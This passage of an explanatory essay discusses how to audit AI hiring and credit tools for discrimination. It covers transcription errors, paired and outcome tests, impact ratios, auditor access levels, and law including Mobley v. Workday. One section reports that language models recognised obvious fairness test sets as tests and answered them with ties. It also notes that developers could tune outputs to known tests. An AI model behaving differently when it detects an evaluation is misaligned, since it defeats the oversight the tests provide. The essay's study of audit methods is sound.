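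| Software edits one recording | The words and the speaker | Side effects of the editing, and related cues such as formants |

Using many speakers for each group reduces the risk that one unusual voice decides the result. Testers can also measure how much the output changes when nothing important has. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, had software speak 120 texts in 24 voices and ten styles, and generated some of the recordings again with the same settings. They then calculated

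effect of voice = average change between two voices − average change between two versions of the same voice

Shamsaie and Modarressi subtract the effect of random variation in both the synthetic speech and the model's answers. This doesn't remove errors that the speech synthesizer makes consistently for one accent. They used only one synthesizer and acknowledge that they can't rule such errors out. They also stress that a synthetic voice represents an accent or age as listeners perceive it, not a real person's background.

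A finding of no difference needs equally careful interpretation. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) had models choose the better of two replies to a speaker, where the right choice depended on tone of voice. A model that chose wrongly might have missed the tone, or detected it without knowing which reply suited it. To distinguish these causes, the researchers also asked each model to name the emotion and, in a separate test, to choose a reply after being told the emotion in writing. Some models passed both tests on an item but still chose the wrong reply when they had to recognize the emotion and choose a reply in a single task.

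Listeners may also be unable to hear the difference in the recordings themselves. On the single-sentence version of this task, seven independent listeners chose correctly only 54% to 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If an interview system gives the same score to calm and nervous versions of an answer, a tester should first check that people can hear the nervousness.

When these checks succeed, researchers can use altered audio to show that a change in the voice changes the output. They don't need to see the model's internal activity or locate the accent at any particular moment.

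### Errors that enter through the transcript

In a cascade, a voice can affect the result only by changing the transcript. Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Shamsaie and Modarressi cite a test of five commercial speech recognizers in which the average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. At those rates, the transcript of a 200-word interview answer would have 70 errors for a Black speaker and 38 for a white speaker.

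Suppose a speech recognizer transcribes an applicant's "I led the audit" as "I let the audit," and a text model then gives the answer a low score. An attribution method might correctly highlight "let," but the transcript doesn't show that the applicant never said it or that her accent caused the error. Removing names and other signs of identity from the transcript wouldn't help, because the wrong word would still be there.

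Some errors arise before recognition starts and don't show up in a transcript. Lin, Tsai and colleagues describe systems that treat a long pause as the end of an answer and so cut off people who pause mid-sentence. They also cite evidence that phone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

Newer recognizers make fewer errors, but it is unclear how much of the gap between groups remains. In the accent study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, a small version of the recognizer Whisper had error rates between 10.8% and 11.5% for all six accents. However, the study used cloned voices, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite tests in which Whisper did markedly worse on second-language accents than on American English.

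Speech recognizers can be less accurate for some groups without biasing the scores based on their transcripts. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed each interview by hand and with four automatic methods, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial recognizers were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was a person's second language, but these errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores.

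One possible reason is that a score depends on many words, so a few mistakes have little effect. The models may also have learned to rely on words that the recognizers usually get right. In that case, the result might not hold if an employer changes recognizers without retraining the scoring model. An average over a large group can also hide severe errors for a few people.

The ACLU (2025) filed a complaint for a Deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for the software company Intuit for several years and applied for a promotion. The application required an automated video interview from the vendor HireVue. The complaint alleges that the system was unlikely to recognize her speech accurately because of her deaf accent. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios (*AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025) that the company's assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related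 skills.

An auditor can test for this problem without explaining the scoring model. A person transcribes the same recorded answers, and the auditor runs the scoring model on both transcripts:

effect of transcription = score from the automatic transcript − score from the human transcript

If the effect is more negative for one group, transcription errors are lowering that group's scores. The same comparison works for one applicant if the employer kept the recording.

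## What tests of inputs and outcomes can show without an explanation

Scoring two transcripts of the same interview can show that transcription errors cost an applicant points, even if nobody can explain the scoring model. Auditors can answer many questions about discrimination in a similar way, by changing inputs or comparing outcomes. But an explanation seems to offer a shortcut:

- The explanation lists what the model used.
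- The applicant's sex is not on the list.
- Therefore, the model did not use her sex.

### What a missing attribute proves

The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and none of the tools described so far guarantees that. When an input contains two cues and either alone would cause a rejection, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Attribution graphs omit an input's influence on attention, and written reasoning often omits a factor that changed the decision.

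Even a perfect list of the words behind Emily Carter's rejection might contain "Emily" and "chess" but not "female." The absence of sex from the list would then be accurate but uninformative. The auditor would have to recognize the listed words as proxies, which is easy for a first name but hard for a hedging phrase or a feature of dialect.

How much a missing attribute should reassure an auditor depends on how often the tool would have listed it if the model had used it. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the sentence about religion went with a different decision. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that religion affected a decision, and that the model never cites religion when it played no part. If the explanation does not mention religion, the chance becomes

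0.5 × 0.876 / (0.5 × 0.876 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

The explanation has lowered the auditor's estimate by only three percentage points. A tool that caught 95% of the cases in which the attribute mattered would lower the estimate to about 5%. But measuring a tool's detection rate requires cases where the attribute is known to have mattered. Auditors usually find these by changing the input and comparing decisions, and an auditor who can do that can test the system directly.

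### Changing the input

Researchers used paired tests on people long before they used them on language models. They sent employers fictitious applications that differed in the applicant's name and counted the replies. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues proposed the same method for auditing models.

Auditing works better on models than on employees in some ways. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that employees who know they are being audited can misreport how they would decide, while an auditor can easily query a model repeatedly. The auditor can also test a model before anyone uses it and reuse the test after the developer changes the model's design.

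If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, and its answer changes when an auditor replaces "women's" with "men's" in a résumé, then that replacement caused the change, whatever happened inside the model. If the answer stays the same, the auditor has learned only that this replacement doesn't change the answer to that question about that résumé.

Bias can depend on what a model is asked, so an audit that tests only hiring decisions can miss a gap in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on résumés that were identical except for names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men. But when asked what to pay a successful candidate, all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average.

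A paired test can also miss a disadvantage that comes from real differences between applicants. Suppose a screener ignores names but rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps. Changing "Emily" to "Edward" has no effect, yet the screener rejects more women. The auditor has to look at real applicants to detect this.

### Comparing groups of applicants

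The usual measure for comparing groups is the impact ratio. New York City's rule on bias audits, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, defines it for selection decisions as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens applicants for job A and selects 50 of 100 people in group 1 and 30 of 100 in group 2. The impact ratio for group 2 is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the US standard known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 may lead to an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation:

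z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. For job A, z is 0.20 / 0.069, or 2.9, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Without this test, the ratio would often raise false alarms. If everyone in two groups of 30 had a 50% chance of selection, the ratio would fall below 0.8 more than a third of the time.

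A comparison of outcomes captures every way group membership can affect a decision, such as through a name, a dialect, a college or an error in a transcript, even if nobody thought of it in advance. But the comparison also reflects any differences in qualifications, so a low ratio between two groups' selection rates doesn't show that the model treated equally qualified people differently.

A ratio near 1 between women's and men's outcomes doesn't rule out discrimination. If a model lowers women's scores but the women who apply are better qualified, the two effects can cancel. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that outcome measures can miss a model that reaches equal results through proxies or discriminatory reasoning.

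### How combining jobs can hide a gap

Now suppose the same tool also screens applicants for job B, where the figures are reversed.

| Job | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| A and B combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job has a large gap, but the combined figures show none. Combining jobs can also create a gap where no job has one. Suppose the acceptance rate for both groups is 60% for job C and 20% for job D. If 80 people from group 1 apply for C and 20 for D, 52 are accepted. If 20 people from group 2 apply for C and 80 for D, 28 are accepted. The ratio of group 2's acceptance rate to group 1's is 0.54 for the two jobs combined, although it is 1 for each job.

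Something similar happened with real hiring tools. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position.

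Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 and matches what researchers at pymetrics reported earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, 10.6% of the remaining positions had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at these positions as often as the most selected group, about 11,500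 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced.

The game data contained no names or colleges, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. The disparity still appeared in the outcomes, but an auditor looking for race in an accurate list of what a model used would have found only measurements of how people played.

The outcomes don't show what caused the disparity, which could be the games, the employees chosen as examples, or differences between the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to examine. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total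 as a result.

They mainly recommend calculating impact ratios separately for each position. They note that the worked example in New York City's official guidance appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which could hide gaps like these.

### How many applicants an outcome test needs

Examining each job separately has a cost, because it leaves fewer people in each comparison. The number needed in each group depends on the selection rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the formula

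n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

A value of 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 51.5% and 48.5% takes about 4,400 people per group. The gap is squared in the denominator, so a 10-point gap would take about 390 people per group and a 1-point gap about 39,000.

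Many of the gaps described in earlier sections were only 2 or 3 points, and few employers receive enough applications for one job to detect them. The positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average. If a position with that many applications had the racial mix of the whole dataset, about 340 applicants would be known to be White and 90 known to be Black, and the smallest gap a test could reliably detect would be about 17 points. At a White selection rate of 58%, a gap of 12 points already violates the four-fifths rule, so a test of an average position would often miss a violation.

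For very small groups, no result can be statistically significant. If a tool rejects 40% of all applicants, it will reject all three people in a group of three by chance 6.4% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power" zone. In its example, which also uses a 40% overall rejection rate, the test finds a disparity in a group of ten only if at least eight people are rejected. Small group sizes are a particular problem when testing combinations of attributes, such as disabled women over 60, because few applicants for any one job are likely to share them.

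Missing records further limit what these audits can show. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules don't allow auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who doesn't report it drops out of that part of the analysis. The rules also call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but include no method for judging that.

### Why pairs need fewer

In an outcome test, much of the chance variation comes from differences between applicants. A paired test removes these by using the same résumé twice. Since only pairs with different decisions count, the number needed depends on how often decisions differ. If D is the share of pairs with different decisions and d is the gap, McNemar's test needs about

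n = [ 1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − d²) ]² / d²

The table shows how many pairs would detect a 3-point gap.

| Only version 1 selected | Only version 2 selected | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 9% | 6% | 1,310 |
| 26.5% | 23.5% | 4,360 |

In the last row, the two decisions agree only half the time, as they would for two unrelated applicants with selection rates near 50%, so pairing saves nothing. Pairing helps when the model usually makes the same decision for both versions, which is common when only a name changes.

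Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini selected only the candidate with the White name in 381 of 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 527. The gap was 0.61 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.87. If the test had instead compared two unrelated groups of 24,024 applicants, with the same selection rate of about 48%, any gap below about 0.9 points would have been within the range of chance.

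These figures assume that the pairs are independent. A tester who makes 430 pairs from only 12 résumés has much less evidence than 430 independent pairs would provide, because pairs made from the same résumé share its peculiarities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the margins of error reported in typical language-model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. To address a similar problem, it treats all versions of one question as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues did much the same with the four pairs they made for each job posting.

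The 430 pairs measure the effect of changing a name, while the 4,400 real applicants per group measure the difference in results from all causes combined. The pairs therefore can't replace real applicants, even though fewer are needed.

### How the test itself affects the result

Someone has to choose which attribute to vary or compare. Programs that propose unstated factors can help, but they can also miss some. Even a well-chosen attribute may have a different effect in the test than in real use. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, for example, adding company details changed the effect.

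Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much an audit's design matters in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on fictitious job and loan applications and on descriptions of emergency patients. In one version of the test, a model ranked four copies of the same application, each under a name that suggested a different race. The models could give equal ranks, and they ranked all four copies equally every time.

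These equal ranks are little evidence that a model would rank real candidates fairly. The models also gave equal ranks every time when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what the request had been for, they described both kinds of request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Four nearly identical applications are easy to recognize as a test, and a tie is the sensible answer in any case.

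Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave the models sets of four applications that differed in quality. Across many sets, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and every place in the list. The models never ranked all four equally, and they described only 2% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers found no racial or gender gap, in this format or the others, that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The first candidate in the list gained an average of 0.11 places. This effect was larger than any demographic effect in the rankings, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

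They also planted disparities of known size in the rankings of patients to see what their method could detect. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been zero. A report of "no bias" would be far more useful if it included such a check, because readers could see how large a disparity the test might have missed.

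A paired design can easily go wrong, as happened in one of the researchers' side tests. They reworded the instructions but accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications got an average rating of 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the ones with White names. With the original wording, the same two groups of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

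Even a correctly measured effect of a name doesn't show what caused it, because names also suggest social class, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge. In a whole set of real applications, there are many more possible causes. An auditor can narrow them down by changing one cue at a time, but each new question needs a new test.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The last column of the table applies them to Emily Carter's case.

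| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Would "men's chess club" have changed the decision? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | How close was the decision? |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Did the model infer her sex and use it? |
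| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own tests | Where might the model have learned this, and did the developer know? |

A paired test can be much more sensitive if the auditor sees the model's probabilities as well as its decisions. Changing a word may lower the probability of "interview" without changing the decision, and an auditor needs the probabilities to measure that drop from that pair.

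Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they choose. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its reasoning. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the problem. Outputs also don't show whether a fault lies in the model or in another part of the system, such as a filter placed in front of it.

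They also argue that white-box methods can provide evidence that a problem is absent, whereas a finite number of queries can only find problems. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations.

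This argument is weaker for hiring, because a probe for sex will usually succeed on résumés whether or not the model uses the information. The auditor would have to show that later layers don't use it for any résumé, and current methods can't do that for a large model.

Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because the results apply to the exact model in use. Training data and code can suggest where to look, but the same data can produce models that behave very differently, as in the example of the retrained credit models. Black-box tests also don't require a company to reveal its trade secrets, and an auditor can run the same test on products from different vendors.

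They go too far in saying such tests are guaranteed to show how a system would behave in practice. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study could recognize an obvious test, and a test with short prompts can miss a gap that appears with an employer's real prompts. But white-box tests also depend on the prompts the auditor chooses. For example, Nguyen and Tan's edit worked on one prompt format and failed on another.

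The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful for finding failures. They also suggest giving auditors more access without handing over the model, for example by letting them run analyses on the company's servers or work in a secure room on its premises.

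The evidence an auditor needs depends on what they have to decide. Outputs and applicant records are enough to show that a name changes a model's decisions, that one group is selected less often, or that an update has widened a gap between groups. An employer could stop using a tool on that evidence alone. Karvonen and Marks needed the model's activations to find out whether a college's name affected decisions through its association with race or through the college's reputation. A vendor that wants to repair a model may also need its training data, because removing one cue can leave others that carry the same information.

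## What discrimination law asks to be explained

An employer can drop a screening tool as soon as its results look bad, but a rejected applicant who sues has to prove a specific kind of discrimination. US law recognizes two main kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than others, without sufficient justification.

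To prove disparate treatment, Emily Carter would have to show that the employer rejected her because she is a woman, so the case depends on the employer's reason for the decision. To prove disparate impact, she would start with figures on how many women and men the tool let through. She wouldn't have to show that anyone intended any gap between the two.

### What each kind of claim requires

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists three things an applicant must prove in a disparate impact claim: a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between the two. Unlike in a disparate treatment claim, the applicant doesn't have to show that she was qualified. Under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, the employer can then defend the practice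 as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

Disparate treatment cases often depend on the employer's stated reason. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination if it finds the reason false. An employer that repeats a model's written explanation in court therefore risks giving a false reason. If the model rejected an applicant with eight years of experience for "insufficient experience", but a test shows it would have rejected the same applicant with fifteen, the reason looks like a pretext.

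A false reason is weaker evidence of bias when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a manager. A manager who gives a false reason usually knows the real one and may be hiding it, but a model can produce a false reason even when the decision involved no bias. This happened when GPT-4o-mini's explanations to employees listed their years of experience as a factor against them.

Causation in discrimination law is close to the idea behind counterfactual tests. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An auditor can do this to a model, but disparate treatment generally also requires intent. It is unclear how the intent requirement applies when a model learned from its training data to treat women differently and nobody at the company knew. The law protects men and White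 applicants too, so the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in favor of women and Black candidates could also lead to claims.

The table matches what the parties may have to prove with the evidence that could prove it.

| Point to prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| A cue to the applicant's sex changed the decision | Paired tests on the same application and the same version of the model |
| The model responded to sex, not to something else the cue suggests | Edits to the model's activations, or tests with many different cues |
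| Someone intended the difference | Emails, contracts, settings and testimony |
| The tool selects one group less often | Applicants' records and results for each job |
| The tool caused the gap in hiring | The tool's results, compared with decisions made without it |
| The criterion is related to the job | A study of how well people with different scores later performed |
| A less harmful alternative existed | The same applications, run through a modified tool |

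The table omits attribution scores and written reasons because neither can establish any of these points on its own. They can still suggest which cues to test.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to an explanation, but lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires these reasons to be specific, and Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to include the principal ones. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

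In a circular published in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms and stated that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. In a footnote, it warned that methods that explain a model after the fact, a description that fits SHAP and LIME, only approximate the model. It added that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

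The CFPB withdrew this 2022 circular on May 12, 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a 2023 circular on the reasons in credit notices and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The act, the regulation and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons, and the 2022 circular created no legal duties of its own. But the agency no longer explicitly warns lenders that they must validate after-the-fact explanations.

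An unfaithful explanation would not satisfy this duty. If a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's zip code but the letter cites her income, the letter is wrong even if the lender believes it, and she may have no way to find out.

Even accurate reasons depend on a choice of baseline. The official interpretation allows lenders that use points systems to compare an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Here are some invented figures:

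| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Debt | 25 | 32 | 45 |

The applicant is 10 points short on income and 7 on debt compared with people who barely passed, so income is the main reason for her rejection. But debt becomes the main reason if the lender compares her with all applicants, because she is then 14 points short on income and 20 on debt. A lender using a points system at least knows how many points each factor contributed, while one using a neural network must first estimate the contributions with an attribution method, which can add errors.

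*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in January 2026, could bring some related rights to hiring. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold compiles scored profiles of applicants without telling them, and that consumer reporting law covers this. If they win, applicants could be able to learn about their profiles and challenge them. That would help someone whose profile contains a mistake, but it wouldn't necessarily explain how the model turned the profile into a score.

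### Explanations under European law

The leading European ruling concerns a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that the company had neither given her meaningful information nor properly explained why it couldn't.

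In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then held that she could require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

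The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. But a counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out discrimination. Suppose a system would have accepted a customer if she had earned €200 more a month, or if she had been a man. A company that mentions only the income has told her the truth but left out the effect of her sex. To find that effect, someone has to test whether the decision changes when the customer's sex does.

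This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't always avoid the duty by having an employee approve decisions based on the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers decisions with meaningful human involvement. It applies to most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

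Article 86 doesn't explicitly require an account of the model's internal reasoning, though a false account of the system's role would hardly be meaningful. An employer might answer that the tool ranked Emily Carter 40th of 200 applicants and that the recruiter interviewed the top 20. Courts will have to decide whether that answer is enough, since it accurately describes the tool's role but doesn't explain why she ranked 40th.

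The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system. Its starting date is therefore worth checking in the version of the act now in force.

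### A New York law that requires ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit does not have to explain any decision. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often). The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before it uses the tool.

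If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview.

The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. It sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can have a large gap between groups and still comply. It also doesn't require evidence that the scores predict job performance. The ratios can show a disparity, which is the first element of a disparate impact claim, but they don't show what caused it or whether it is justified.

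In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective," as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Complaints had gone to the wrong place, and the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed employers' published audits only superficially. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Since January 2026, it has begun investigating on its own initiative and issued its first fines, according to Mills. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

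### The claims in *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known US lawsuit over AI in hiring is mainly about disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its screening tools and was rejected each time. Three other named plaintiffs have joined him. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has found that they do.

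The claims now cover race, sex, age and disability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarizes the latest ruling on them, from June 2026. Judge Lin allowed claims under California law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

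She also allowed the plaintiff Jill Hughes to argue that hiring tools can use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes Workday's statement to reporters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits." Even if that is accurate, it doesn't answer Hughes's claim. Employment gaps are not a protected trait, but a tool that penalizes them could still reject more disabled people.

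The plaintiffs challenge three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports a result such as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. The last two come from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

### The vendor's AI and the employer's criteria

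Workday doesn't employ the people its customers hire, so the plaintiffs argue that it acts as the customers' agent. In July 2024, Judge Lin found this plausible but set a limit. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignores everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not responsible. Workday's alleged role was different because its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

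The same limit applied in May 2025, when she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. The action covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations." Under her order, applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the tool either sent the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The action excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

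An applicant's place in the case therefore depends on which parts of the whole system drove her rejection, rather than which single words did. She needs to know whether the employer had switched on Workday's AI, what result it gave and which filters the employer had set. She can find this out from ordinary records but not from a heat map of her résumé.

Workday objected that its tools may affect applicants differently at different employers. Judge Lin replied that this is true of nearly every large disparate impact case, and that a shared practice can still have a net effect that statistics can prove. That answer may be enough at this stage, but combined figures can hide gaps at individual positions, as the pymetrics data showed, or suggest a gap that no position has. Comparing applicants within each position would avoid both errors but would require detailed records.

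### Who holds the applicants' data

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting those records. Some employers had responded to their subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday, but on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. She concluded that Workday does not control the data because its contracts let it release the data under a court order but give it no right to obtain the data on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

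Judge Lin then asked for a second look at whether Workday nevertheless possesses the data, since it is on Workday's servers. In July the answer was again no. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the data is in separate, password-protected customer accounts, which Workday's contracts forbid it from accessing freely.

Magistrate Judge Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests its tools and still withhold the results from the plaintiffs. But she ordered Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

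To show that the model selects fewer people over 40, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how old they were and what result each person got. They don't need to understand the model, so their obstacle is different from the ones interpretability researchers face.

### The motions set for March 2027

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two court filings that Workday made on November 10, 2026, both relying partly on this missing evidence. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants. The other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored or screened their applications.

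Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If so, the plaintiffs still lack expert evidence on two of the three elements of the age claim, the disparity and its cause. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin suggested estimating applicants' ages from their graduation years, so a proxy could help prove discrimination as well as cause it. Workday may not be entirely responsible for the gap in the evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 a judge said evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel."

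Workday also argues from a comparison of employers. In their declarations, the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This could be important if it described the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so we would expect them to report similar outcomes from both groups of employers whether or not the tools have an effect.

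A better comparison would be

effect of the tool = age gap where employers use it − age gap where they don't

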